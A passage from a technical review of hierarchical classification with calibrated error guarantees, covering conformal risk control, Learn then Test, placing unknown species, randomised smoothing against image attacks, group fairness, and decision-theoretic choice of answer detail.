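The second term covers the worst case, in which the new example has the largest possible loss. With 19 photographs and a loss of 1 for each missed label, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1. This allows at most one miss, so the threshold is again the 18th smallest score.

In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues also started from the most likely leaf and moved up. They defined the loss as the number of steps from the answer up to the nearest class that contains the true label, divided by 14, the depth of the hierarchy. In the eight-leaf example, calling a Labrador a tabby is two steps off, calling it a cat is one, and calling it an animal is none. They calibrated a ResNet-152 model on 30,000 images, with the limit on average loss set at α = 0.05, and tested it on another 20,000. Over 1,000 random splits, the average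 loss was 0.0499.

A limit of 0.05 allows an average distance of 0.7 steps, so 70% of the answers could be wrong by one step each. This result therefore does not mean that 95% of the answers were right. The distance-based loss probably explains why conformal risk control missed its accuracy targets by far more than DARTS in Goren and colleagues' comparison. With Climbing and a loss of 1 for every wrong answer, conformal risk control would give the same threshold as their method.

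### The cost of a single class

Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, measured how much detail is lost when the answer must be a single class that contains the truth 90% of the time. On photographs of 1,000 plant species, where the classifier's top choice was right only 42% of the time, a single class covered 521 species on average. An unrestricted prediction set averaged 25.5 species, but describing it took about 24 separate names. The taxonomy had three levels (family, genus and species), so moving up one level could add many species at once. Less detail was lost where the classifier was more accurate. For 93 types of mouse brain cell, with 85% accuracy, a single class covered 4.9 types and an unrestricted set covered 1.1.

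Mortier and colleagues also tried allowing answers of up to three classes. For a photograph of the wildflower *Lotus corniculatus*, the answer had to be the root of the hierarchy when only one class was allowed, but with three it could be three individual species, including the right one. On average, though, answers of up to three classes still covered 390 plant species.

To keep such sets nested, the algorithm adds labels in order of probability. Each time, it finds the smallest group of permitted classes that contains the new label and everything already included. With two classes allowed, the tabby photograph gives "tabby", then "tabby or Labrador", and then "tabby or dog", because listing the golden retriever separately would require a third class. "Tabby or dog" has a probability of 0.95, the same as "animal", and leaves out the Siamese cat.

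Moving up a level can add a lot of probability at once, which makes it hard to hit a target error rate exactly. Mortier and colleagues therefore choose at random between two neighbouring levels in borderline cases, although this means identical photographs can get different answers. Without the random choice, the single class for the plants covered 999 of the 1,000 species.

### Learn then Test

All these methods require that a more cautious setting never be less safe for any photograph. Max-Coverage does not meet this requirement, as its changing answers for the tabby photograph showed.

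The same problem arises if the user cares only about the error rate among informative answers. In Deng and colleagues' test on 1,000 classes at 90% accuracy, 17% of the answers were the root. The root is always correct, so all the errors were among the other 83% of answers, about 12% of which were wrong. Raising the threshold does not always lower this error rate. If 10 of 100 informative answers are wrong and a higher threshold replaces 10 of the correct ones with the root, the rate rises from 10% to 11%.

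Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the average loss under conformal risk control can be arbitrarily close to the maximum in such cases. One repair is to count a photograph as wrong at a given threshold if it is wrong at that threshold or any higher one. For the tabby photograph under Max-Coverage, this means counting every threshold up to 0.60 as wrong, including those at which the answer was "tabby". The repair restores the guarantee, but it makes answers vaguer than necessary unless photographs rarely go from right to wrong as the threshold rises.

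The other solution is to test each threshold separately, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) do in *Learn then Test*:

1. List the candidate thresholds. For each one, the hypothesis to disprove is that its true error rate exceeds α.
2. Calculate a p-value from the calibration set, which limits the chance of seeing so few errors if that hypothesis were true.
3. Accept the thresholds with small enough p-values, allowing for the number of tests.

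*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple formula for the p-value, exp(−2*n*(α − *R*)²), for a measured error rate *R* below α. With 5,000 answers, α = 0.05 and a required p-value of at most 0.1, a threshold passes with up to 174 errors (3.5%). An exact binomial calculation is less conservative and allows about 230 (4.6%).

Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted chance of a mistake, δ, by the number of tests. With 1,001 thresholds and δ = 0.1, each p-value must be below 0.0001, which allows fewer than 200 errors. Fixed sequence testing avoids this stricter cutoff. It starts with the threshold that looks safest in advance, works towards the more specific answers, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can then pass only if the first bad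 one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used this for ordinary selective classification on ImageNet, with 5,000 calibration images and a 15% limit on the error rate among the answers given. They left out thresholds at which the model answered fewer than 25 images, because so few answers are weak evidence of the error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the true error rate is at most α. This guarantee is one-sided, unlike Goren and colleagues' margin, and statisticians call it "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

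More recent work extends the average kind of guarantee to these cases. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved such a guarantee for stable algorithms, meaning those whose result would barely change if the new example were included in the calibration data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) addresses the same problem.

### A few classes instead of one

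*Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) lets the user choose *m*, the largest number of classes an answer may name. The method returns the combination of up to *m* classes that covers the fewest leaves while having a total probability of at least τ. It finds this combination with an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation over yes-or-no choices. With *m* = 1, the method is the same as Max-Coverage. With *m* = 2 and τ = 0.9, it returns "tabby or dog" for the tabby photograph.

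Zhang and colleagues use fixed sequence testing because the answers for different values of τ need not be nested. With 200 calibration examples, an error limit of 10% and δ = 0.01, a value of τ passes the PAC test if it misses at most 10 times. They also offer an average guarantee, whose test permits 20 misses. This guarantee is less secure, because split conformal prediction would permit only 19 and Angelopoulos and colleagues left open in 2022 whether this kind of search preserves an average guarantee with a finite calibration set. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the measured rates were generally at or above the target.

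One experiment used 262 questions whose answers were years between 1970 and 2020, with a hierarchy made of intervals of years. The language model was right only about a third of the time. For a building completed in 1979, the answer at the 90% level was 1979–2019 with one interval, and 1979, 1997, 2007 or 2015–2019 with four. A plain prediction set listed six separate years, so the four-interval answer had two fewer items but included two more wrong years.

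Den Hengst and colleagues do not fix the number of names. They minimise

number of names + β × number of leaves covered,

where β sets the exchange rate. They used β = 0.04 for ImageNet, so one more name is worth adding if it removes more than 25 leaves. Their algorithm first lists the ways of cutting the tree into classes that do not overlap and together cover every leaf. The eight-leaf tree has 11 such cuts, including {dog, cat, vehicle} and {Labrador, golden retriever, husky, cat, vehicle}. The algorithm treats the classes in each cut as an ordinary list of labels and calibrates a conformal predictor for it. For a new photograph, it runs the predictors and returns the cheapest answer.

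Picking the best-scoring of 11 answers gives the method 11 chances to go wrong, so a Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate of 0.1 by 11, leaving about 0.009 for each predictor. On a large tree this would make the answers very cautious, so the algorithm uses the plain prediction set for each photograph to discard cuts that are too coarse, which leaves fewer tests to correct for. Den Hengst and colleagues' theorem covers a single fixed cut and does not by itself cover this discarding step. In the ImageNet test with a 98% target, the full method's answers contained the truth 98.5% of the time, compared with 96.3% without the Bonferroni correction.

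They compared the methods on ImageNet at a 90% target:

| Method | Containment rate | Names | Leaves covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction set | 89.8% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Narrowest class covering that set | 94.9% | 1 | 114.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 4 classes | 92.6% | 1.64 | 21.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 8 classes | 91.9% | 2.13 | 10.5 |
| Den Hengst and colleagues | 90.4% | 1.49 | 3.6 |

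At this target the hierarchy hardly helps, since the plain sets already average fewer than two names. It helps more at 98%, where den Hengst and colleagues' method cut the average set from 11 names to 4.4. For example, it answered "lizard" where the plain set listed four kinds of lizard. But the average number of leaves covered rose from 11 to 92, partly because some answers were as vague as "whole", which it gave for the tape player. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues' method is not quite even. That method minimises a different quantity, and its sets were larger partly because they contained the right answer more often than the 90% target required. Den Hengst and colleagues also ran it with a free solver instead of the commercial one, and with the free solver it produced no result at 98%.

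### An average over cases

A 95% guarantee covers the average over all new cases. It does not mean that each answer has a 95% chance of being right. Suppose a camera trap takes 900 photographs of deer and 100 of wild cats. Using a threshold that carries this guarantee, the classifier answers correctly for 870 of the deer and 80 of the cats. The total of 950 out of 1,000 meets the guarantee, but a biologist who studies only the cats gets a wrong answer for one photograph in five. The PAC guarantee gives more certainty about the overall error rate, but that rate is still an average over deer and cats.

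One solution is to calibrate each group separately, since the argument about ranks also holds within a group. This takes more labelled data. If a tenth of 5,000 calibration photographs show wild cats, that group has only 500 photographs, and its margin is about 1.6 points instead of 0.5. The system also needs a new photograph's group before it can choose the threshold. The group can be based on the camera or the time of day, but not on the species, because that is what the system is trying to identify.

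Angelopoulos and colleagues' 2022 paper avoids this problem by showing that when several limits each require their own threshold, the most cautious threshold satisfies them all. The species then has to be known only for the calibration photographs. One can find the threshold that gives 95% for deer and the one that gives 95% for wild cats, and use the higher of the two for every new photograph. The deer then get vaguer answers than they need. The cats as a whole reach 95%, but cats photographed at night may still fall below it. Smaller groups would help, but each needs its own calibration examples, and no calibration set has enough to give a guarantee for one particular photograph.

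## Do coarser answers hold up under unfamiliar inputs and attacks?

Calibration can guarantee an error rate only if the new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*). In practice, someone moves the camera to another forest, a species appears that was missing from the training data, or an attacker alters an image. A specific answer such as "Labrador" may then be wrong, and the coarser answer "dog" is a useful fallback only if it is still correct.

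### A threshold set on old data

In the earlier camera-trap example, the classifier was right about 97% of the deer and 80% of the wild cats, and it reached 95% overall because most of the photographs showed deer. At a site where half the animals are cats, the same classifier with the same threshold would be right about 88% of the time. A threshold strict enough to give 95% accuracy on each species separately would give at least 95% on any mixture of the two.

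That protection ends when the photographs themselves change, for instance because of fog or a new lens. If the classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy, more answers move up the tree, becoming vaguer but mostly staying right. If its confidence stays high, it gives wrong specific answers and the threshold does not stop them. The old calibration set cannot show which will happen. The safest remedy is to label some photographs from the new site and calibrate again.

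### Placing an unknown species

If a classifier never learned the dachshund breed, it has no correct breed label for a dachshund, but "dog" is still correct. In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried to find the narrowest known class that contains an unknown object. They gave each broader class an extra subclass, such as "other cat", and got training examples for it by hiding known classes. A photograph of a Persian cat serves as an example of "other cat" if Persians are hidden, and of "other animal" if all cats are hidden.

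Lee and colleagues' best system placed 18.8% of unknown objects under exactly the right class on ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes and about 16,000 unknown ones. The figure was 53.6% on a set of 50 kinds of animal and 43.3% on a set of 200 bird species. An adapted version of DARTS scored 10.9%, 36.8% and 40.4% on the same three datasets. Every method was tuned to give the correct most specific class for half of the images from known classes. These figures understate how often the answers were true, because a correct but overly general answer, such as "animal" for an unknown dog, counted as an error.

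*ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) tested the coarse label more directly. For images of unknown classes, it checked whether the classifier chose the right class, looking only at the level of the tree where the right answer lay. It compared the usual method of adding up leaf probabilities with a separate network trained for each level.

| Images | Summed leaf probabilities | Separate network |
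|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 68.5% | 70.1% |
| Plants and animals | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| Aircraft | 50.3% | 67.3% |

When the fine label could not be right, the summed coarse label was wrong for between a quarter and a half of the images. For aircraft, the classifier identified the exact variant about 85% of the time when it had been trained on that variant. When it had not, it found the right family or manufacturer only half the time. Wallin and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on fine distinctions relies on details that a new variant lacks, while a network trained on broad classes learns what their members share.

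A working system must also find the right level by itself. ProHOC estimates the chance of "some other dog" from two quantities. The first is the probability that the breed network puts on things that are not dogs. For the first photograph in the running example, the network gives 0.40 to Labrador, 0.30 to golden retriever and 0.10 to husky, which leaves 0.20. The second is the entropy of the split among the three breeds, which is higher when the split is more even, and here it is 0.97. The two add up to 1.17, and the known breeds have a total of 0.80, so if the animal is a dog, ProHOC gives an unknown breed a probability of 1.17 / (1.17 + 0.80) = 0.59. A blurred Labrador could produce the same numbers, but this does little harm, since "dog" is right in both cases.

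ProHOC found exactly the right class for 30% of the unknown objects, 36% of the unknown species and 23% of the unknown aircraft. An earlier method, which moves down the tree and stops when its confidence drops below a threshold, found it for 8% to 14%, even though Wallin and colleagues chose its thresholds using the test data. It usually gave answers that were too specific. ProHOC's tendency to give coarser answers lowered its accuracy on known species. It named the right leaf for 58% of their images, compared with 72% for an ordinary classifier. But its answers for known species were closer to the truth on average, so it must have replaced some distant errors with nearby broader classes.

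The follow-up *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) examined the cases where ProHOC gave a broader class on the species data. Only 59% of those answers were true, meaning they named the right class or one of its ancestors. The rest were too specific or on the wrong branch. ProHOC's confidence that an animal was an unknown species within a given genus was unrelated to accuracy, but its confidence that the animal belonged anywhere in that genus, known species included, did track accuracy. A threshold on this broader confidence score, which like Climbing's is a sum over everything under the class, can therefore still separate good coarse answers from bad ones.

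The follow-up also found that a model learning from its own labels can go wrong, placing unknown species in narrower and narrower groups as training continues. Most of the correct labels came in a first wave and the wrong ones later, so Wallin and colleagues stopped accepting new labels for each class after that first wave. With 20 labelled photographs per known species, the system did about as well as one trained on all the labels. However, the unknown species in the test had also appeared, unlabelled, in training.

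Detecting that a species is unknown is easier than placing it. In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system on a set of Central American insects, and it rated a randomly chosen unknown species as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one 98.4% of the time. The system learns a separate boundary around each known species, because an unknown insect that closely resembles a known one can cause a confident error. A coarser answer does not correct this error when the two insects belong to different branches of the hierarchy. For example, an unknown hoverfly that looks like a wasp can get a high total probability for "wasp", which makes the coarse answer wrong too.

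General-purpose models have had the same trouble. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on photographs of insects, asking for the order, family, genus and species, or "Unknown" if the model was unsure. About half of the insects were rare species from Central and South America that the models had almost certainly never seen. OpenAI's o3 scored 100 out of 100 for naming the order, such as beetles or flies, of the familiar species, but 53 for the rare ones. The best score any model achieved for naming the family fell from 44 to 17. The two sets of photographs came from different sources, which may explain part of the drop, and the models are now well out of date. Still, the models made these errors even though an order is a very broad class and they had been told they could answer "Unknown".

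### What an attacker can achieve

An attacker can make a neural network change its answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Coarser answers make some of these attacks harder and others easier. Suppose a classifier uses Climbing with a threshold of 0.75, so that it answers "dog" for the first photograph, and an attacker can shift some of the probability.

| Attacker's aim | Probability to shift |
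|---|---|
| Change the most likely leaf from Labrador to golden retriever | just over 0.05 |
| Change the answer from "dog" to "animal" | just over 0.05 |
| Change the answer from "dog" to the root | just over 0.20 |
| Change the answer from "dog" to "cat" | 0.60 |

The first attack fools an ordinary classifier but leaves "dog" in place. Forcing a false coarse answer takes a far larger change to the image, while forcing an empty one takes a change only a third as large. Prediction sets have a similar weakness. If an attacker spreads the probability evenly over the eight leaves, each gets 0.125, which is below the cut-off of 0.22 from the earlier calibration example, so the set is empty. If the method instead adds labels until they total 0.9, the set contains all eight. These uninformative answers do little damage if a person then looks at the image, but they may be all the attacker needs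 if the system lets unidentified objects through.

These amounts of probability do not measure how much the image has to change. In an undefended network, a tiny change to the pixels can shift nearly all of the probability from one end of the tree to the other. The coarser answer offers little protection unless some defence limits this shift.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides such a limit for any classifier:

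1. Add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and classify the noisy copy.
2. Repeat this many times, for example 100, and count the votes for each class.
3. Test whether the leading class would win more than a share τ of the votes, such as 0.75, if the voting went on forever. If the votes are not clear enough, abstain.
4. Otherwise, certify the class against every change to the image smaller than the radius *R* = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

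Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, a share of 0.75 becomes 0.67. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The method works because a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so few votes can switch. At worst, a change of size *d* reduces the winning class's share of the votes from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). As long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), that share stays above one half and no other class can win.

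The votes for a broader class include the votes for all its leaves, so its radius is at least as large as any of theirs. Suppose 55% of the votes for an object are for "car" and 40% are for "truck". "Car" is safe only up to 0.13σ, but "vehicle", with their combined 95%, is safe up to 1.64σ.

### AdaptiveCertify

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, applied this to segmentation, in which a program labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or person. An earlier method, SegCertify, abstains on any pixel whose votes are too divided. Anani and colleagues found that the votes were often divided between related classes, such as a person and a rider, and their method, AdaptiveCertify, certifies a coarser label for those pixels:

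1. Classify a first batch of noisy copies and average the probabilities for each pixel.
2. Measure the gap between the two most likely classes. The smaller the gap, the higher the level of the tree assigned to the pixel.
3. Classify a second batch, and count each vote for the class that contains it at the assigned level. At the level of "vehicle", votes for "car" and "truck" count together.
4. Test whether the leading class has more than the share τ, with a correction for testing so many pixels at once. Certify the pixel if it passes and abstain if it fails.

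The second batch is necessary because using the same votes to choose the level and to test it would make the test too lenient.

To compare the two methods, Anani and colleagues defined Certified Information Gain, which is the average score over all pixels. A pixel with a correct certified label scores the information that label retains, and a pixel with a wrong or missing label scores zero. With 19 classes, for example, a correct label that covers two of them scores 0.76.

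They tested both methods on 200 images from each of four collections. The table shows the results with 100 noisy copies, τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.33, for a radius of 0.22.

| Images | Pixels without a label: SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Information gain: SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 14% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ACDC (street scenes in bad conditions) | 27% | 22% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
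| PASCAL-Context (varied scenes) | 31% | 26% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| COCO-Stuff (varied scenes, 171 classes) | 28% | 18% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

AdaptiveCertify left fewer pixels unlabelled on every dataset, but the information gain rose by only 0.02, because coarse labels add less to it and some of the new labels were wrong. A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, not that it is correct. Raising the radius from 0.22 to 0.34 by adding more noise also cut AdaptiveCertify's score on Cityscapes from 0.83 to 0.44.

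Even the larger radius, 0.22, covers only very small changes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. In an image of a million pixels with three colour values each, a change of that size spread evenly would alter each value by about 0.0001, far less than the step between two of the 256 brightness levels a screen can show. A sticker that changes 100 pixels by half the brightness range has a size of about 8.7, roughly forty times the radius.

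The certificate also does not rule out forced abstention, so it protects much better against false answers than against uninformative ones. Anani and colleagues state as a theorem that a certified output stays the same within the radius, but the argument about votes proves only that the same class keeps winning. If a class has 80% of the votes, a change of 0.6σ, which is within the 0.67σ radius, can cut its share to 60%. The class still wins, but it no longer reaches 75%, so a system that runs the procedure on the altered image will abstain. An attacker may also be able to narrow the gap in step 2 and push the pixel to a coarser level.

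### Gaps between groups

Confident errors also occur without an attacker, and they can be concentrated in one group of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied five data sets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, a model looks for fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed.

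Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy on such a group. Suppose a model is right about 60 of 100 patients without a tube, and a confidence threshold withholds 40 of the right answers but only 10 of the wrong ones, because its confidence scores tend to be higher for wrong answers. Only 20 of the remaining 50 answers are right, so accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

Jones and colleagues found this pattern when a model identified hair colour in photographs. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. On three other data sets, including the X-rays, the worst-served group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but by different amounts. When the model answered only half of the inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to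 95% for the next worst.

Coarser answers can hide this problem. If the model in the example gave a vague but true answer for each of the 50 withheld patients, the group's accuracy would appear to rise from 60% to 70%, since 50 vague answers and 20 specific ones would be right, but the specific answers would be no better than before. A fairness check should therefore cover the level of detail and the accuracy of the specific answers in each group, as well as the overall error rate.

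Changing the threshold does not remove confident errors. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group before the model abstains at all. Abstaining then improved results for all groups. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

### Rare classes

When all classes share a single threshold, photographs of rare classes are more likely to get a wrong answer than a vague one. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied two collections, one of 1,081 plant species and one of 8,142 species of all kinds. In both, a few species have thousands of photographs and many have only a handful. Prediction sets can contain the correct species for 90% of all photographs and still nearly always leave out the rare species, which include most of the threatened plants.

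Calibrating each species separately fixes the omission but makes the answers very vague. A species with fewer than nine calibration photographs has to be in every prediction set to keep its 90% guarantee, so even the set for a common daisy must include all of these rare species.

Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. The first divides each species' probability by how common the species is. A species with a probability of 0.30 that makes up 3% of the photographs scores 10, while one with a probability of 0.05 that makes up 0.1% scores 50, so it enters the set first. With accurate probabilities, this gives the highest average containment rate across species for a given average set size. Users can also give more weight to the species they care about most, such as threatened ones. The second uses a weighted average of the threshold shared by all species and each species' own threshold.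 This lowers the guaranteed containment rate from 90% to 80%, although they found that the actual rate stayed close to 90%.

Moving up a taxonomic tree also helps because a genus includes its rare species, however little probability they receive. "Genus *Lotus*" is correct for a rare *Lotus* that a short list of likely species would have left out, but it does not alert a botanist that the plant might belong to a threatened species.

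Cresswell and colleagues measured the same trade-off between groups of people. One task was to identify the occupation of a person in a photograph from 20 options. With one threshold for everyone, containment rates differed by up to 11.4 percentage points between age groups, and average set sizes by up to 0.75 labels. Calibrating each age group separately reduced the gap in containment to 2.6 points but widened the gap in set size to 3.16 labels, because the groups that were harder for the model to classify got much larger sets.

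Cresswell and colleagues then tested the sets with 600 participants across three tasks. In the occupation task, separately calibrated sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, though the decrease could be due to chance. In all three tasks, separate calibration made the benefit more unequal than a single threshold did. The researchers therefore recommend equalising the size of the sets instead of their containment rates. That makes sense when a person chooses from the set. If a machine acts on the set directly, nobody can correct a missing label, so equal containment rates matter more.

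## How should the stakes set the level of detail?

Calibration can hold errors to a chosen rate, but someone still has to choose it. They can use decision theory to derive the rate from the value of a correct answer and the harm of a wrong one.

### The price of an error

Suppose a correct answer *v* earns a reward *r_v* and a wrong one costs λ. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

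*r_v p* − λ(1 − *p*) = (*r_v* + λ)*p* − λ.

The last term is the same for every answer, so it does not affect the choice. The rest is the quantity that Deng and colleagues' algorithm maximises, where λ is the penalty, in bits, for an error. If λ is 5, one error cancels out five bits of correct information.

Moving from an answer *v* to a broader answer *w* gives up some expected information and avoids some errors. The move pays when λ is greater than

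(*r_v p_v* − *r_w p_w*) / (*p_w* − *p_v*),

which is the information lost per error avoided. For the first photograph of the running example, with rewards of 3 bits for "Labrador", 1.42 for "dog" and 0.68 for "animal", this gives the same switching points as before:

| Move | Expected bits given up | Errors avoided per answer | Pays when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador to dog | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
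| Dog to animal | 0.49 | 0.15 | 3.25 |
| Animal to root | 0.64 | 0.05 | 12.9 |

Answering "dog" instead of "Labrador" loses almost no information on average, because "Labrador" would usually be wrong and so give no information. Giving no answer makes sense only for someone who would give up 12.9 bits of information, more than four full identifications provide, to avoid one error.

Silence has a value of 0, so an answer is better than silence only when *p* is above λ / (*r_v* + λ). With λ at 9, a leaf needs a probability of 0.75, "dog" needs 0.86 and "animal" needs 0.93. A broader answer needs a higher probability because it has a smaller reward when right and the same penalty when wrong. Climbing applies one threshold to every level. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers "dog" here, although with λ at 9 "dog" is worth less than silence and "animal" is worth slightly more.

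A limit on errors can replace a penalty for them, as in ordinary selective classification. But a small change in the limit can imply a large change in the penalty. If each answer may have at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the classifier answers "animal". If the limit is 4%, it must return the root, which is the right choice only if the penalty λ is above 12.9.

### A coarser class that does not help

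A fixed penalty per error and a limit on the error rate both treat all errors alike. Suppose someone photographs a wild mushroom, and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to an edible species, 0.06 to a deadly species in the same genus, and 0.04 to species in other genera. Under a 5% error limit, the classifier could name the genus, which has a probability of 0.96, but not the edible species. Since the genus includes both the edible species and the deadly one, naming it doesn't tell the person whether the mushroom is safe to eat.

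Raising λ does not help, because no value of λ produces a warning to leave the mushroom alone. If the species is worth 10 bits and the genus 6, the basic rule gives the species for λ up to 54, the genus at higher values, and eventually nothing.

The right advice depends on the value of each action under each possibility. Suppose a good meal is worth 1 and eating the deadly species is worth −1,000. Everything else is worth 0, including eating one of the other species, which are harmless but tasteless. Eating the mushroom then has an expected value of 0.90 − 0.06 × 1,000 = −59.1, against 0 for leaving it. Eating is worthwhile only if the edible species is more than 1,000 times as likely as the deadly one. Even 99.9% confidence in the edible species would not quite be enough if the remaining 0.1% were all on the deadly one.

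In the brain-scan example, "malignant" was a good answer because all three subtypes called for the same urgent response. The better rule is therefore to coarsen along the distinctions that the decision needs:

1. Find the best action for each leaf.
2. Group the leaves that share a best action. Detail within a group makes no difference to this decision.
3. If one group is probable enough, given the costs, name that group.
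4. Otherwise, name the possibilities that stand in the way, recommend the safest action and consider gathering more evidence.

For the mushroom, this leads to an answer like "probably the edible species, but possibly the deadly one, so do not eat it". For a botanist mapping where the genus grows, naming the genus is enough.

More evidence is worth having only if some result would change the action. Suppose a test always clears the edible species but misses 1% of deadly specimens. If the picker eats the mushroom only after a clear result, the expected value is 0.90 − 0.0006 × 1,000 = 0.30, so the test is worth up to 0.30 of a meal. If the test misses 2%, the expected value is −0.30, so the picker should leave the mushroom alone whatever the result, and the test is worthless. A perfect test would be worth 0.90 of a meal.

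### Choosing for the worst case

Expected value depends on accurate probabilities, which are hard to get for rare disasters. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) use a prediction set instead. The decision maker finds each action's worst outcome within the set and picks the action whose worst outcome is best. If the set contains the truth 95% of the time, the result is at least as good as that worst outcome 95% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues proved that no other policy offers a better guarantee of this kind to someone who knows only the set. In finance, this criterion is known as value at risk.

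They tested the method on chest X-rays, with this table of utilities, which they constructed with the help of AI:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a model assigns a patient probabilities of 0.80 for normal, 0.15 for COVID-19 and 0.05 for pneumonia. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility, at 8.0, against 4.75 for more tests. A 95% prediction set contains normal and COVID-19. Within that set, the lowest utility is 0 for doing nothing and 4 for more tests, so under the worst-case rule the patient gets more tests.

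In the experiment, maximising expected utility with a calibrated model led to no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced this to below 10% when α, the permitted share of prediction sets that omit the true answer, was 0.02. Average utility fell by less than 5%.

The 60% is partly a result of the values in the table. Missing a COVID-19 case scores 8 points less than ordering tests, and an unnecessary test scores 6 points less than doing nothing. If normal and COVID-19 are the only possibilities, doing nothing therefore has the higher expected utility until the probability of COVID-19 passes 43%. Anyone appalled by the missed cases would reject those values. If a missed case lost 98 points instead of 8, ordering tests would be the better choice from a probability of about 6%.

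Kiyani and colleagues also design the prediction sets around the decision. Each set contains every condition for which a given action achieves a given minimum utility. If the action is ordering more tests and the minimum is 7, the set is pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. This is in effect a coarser class, "something is wrong with the lungs", based on the available actions instead of a medical taxonomy.

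The worst-case rule ignores everything outside the set. A 90% set for the mushroom can consist of the edible species alone, and the rule then recommends eating it, despite a 6% chance of death. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this by adding a penalty. If *L*_in and *L*_out are the worst losses inside and outside the set, an action's worst possible expected loss is

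*L*_in + α × max(*L*_out − *L*_in, 0).

If a missed meal counts as a loss of 1 and α is 0.1, eating the mushroom scores 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and leaving it scores 1. Leaving it has the lower score, so that is the choice under the corrected rule.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment. With the original utilities, their method made fewer critical mistakes than Kiyani and colleagues' method but had a slightly higher average loss. They then made the penalty for severe mistakes ten times as large. As α rose, Kiyani and colleagues' method deteriorated sharply, while Wang and Dobriban's stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Its average loss nearly matched that of maximising expected utility, which was therefore still hard to beat on average once the utilities penalised severe mistakes heavily.

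The correction can also be too cautious, because it treats the worst outcome outside the set as if it had probability α, however unlikely that outcome is. With α at 0.1, the picker would have to reject any mushroom with a deadly lookalike, even if the chance of a mix-up were one in a million.

An overall guarantee can also hide one dangerous action. A system can meet a 5% limit overall even if surgery, which it rarely recommends, goes wrong for 40% of the patients who have it. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore calibrate so that the limit holds separately for each action. Of the methods compared on the X-ray task, only theirs met a 5% limit for every action. It recommended quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while the others never recommended it. Its prediction sets contained 3.37 of the four conditions on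 average, so they ruled out very little. They could still guide a decision because one of the actions, more tests, is tolerable whatever the patient has.

### What it costs to protect disputed cases

Separate limits can make a system much less useful, as a study of surgical video shows. During gallbladder removal, surgeons sometimes injure the bile duct, usually because they misidentify the anatomy. Guidelines call for them to establish the "critical view of safety" before applying the first clip. One of its three criteria is that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied software that analyzes the video and either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to verify it.

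Three experts rated each video, and Xiang and colleagues call a video disputed if two judged the view insufficient and one judged it sufficient. A threshold calibrated to allow 10% false confirmations on average wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos in the test, or 21%. Xiang and colleagues then used Learn then Test, the method that tests each threshold separately, to apply the 10% limit to disputed videos and to several other groups. False confirmations of disputed videos fell to 2 of 39, but the share of sufficient videos that the software confirmed on time also fell, from 35% to 10%.

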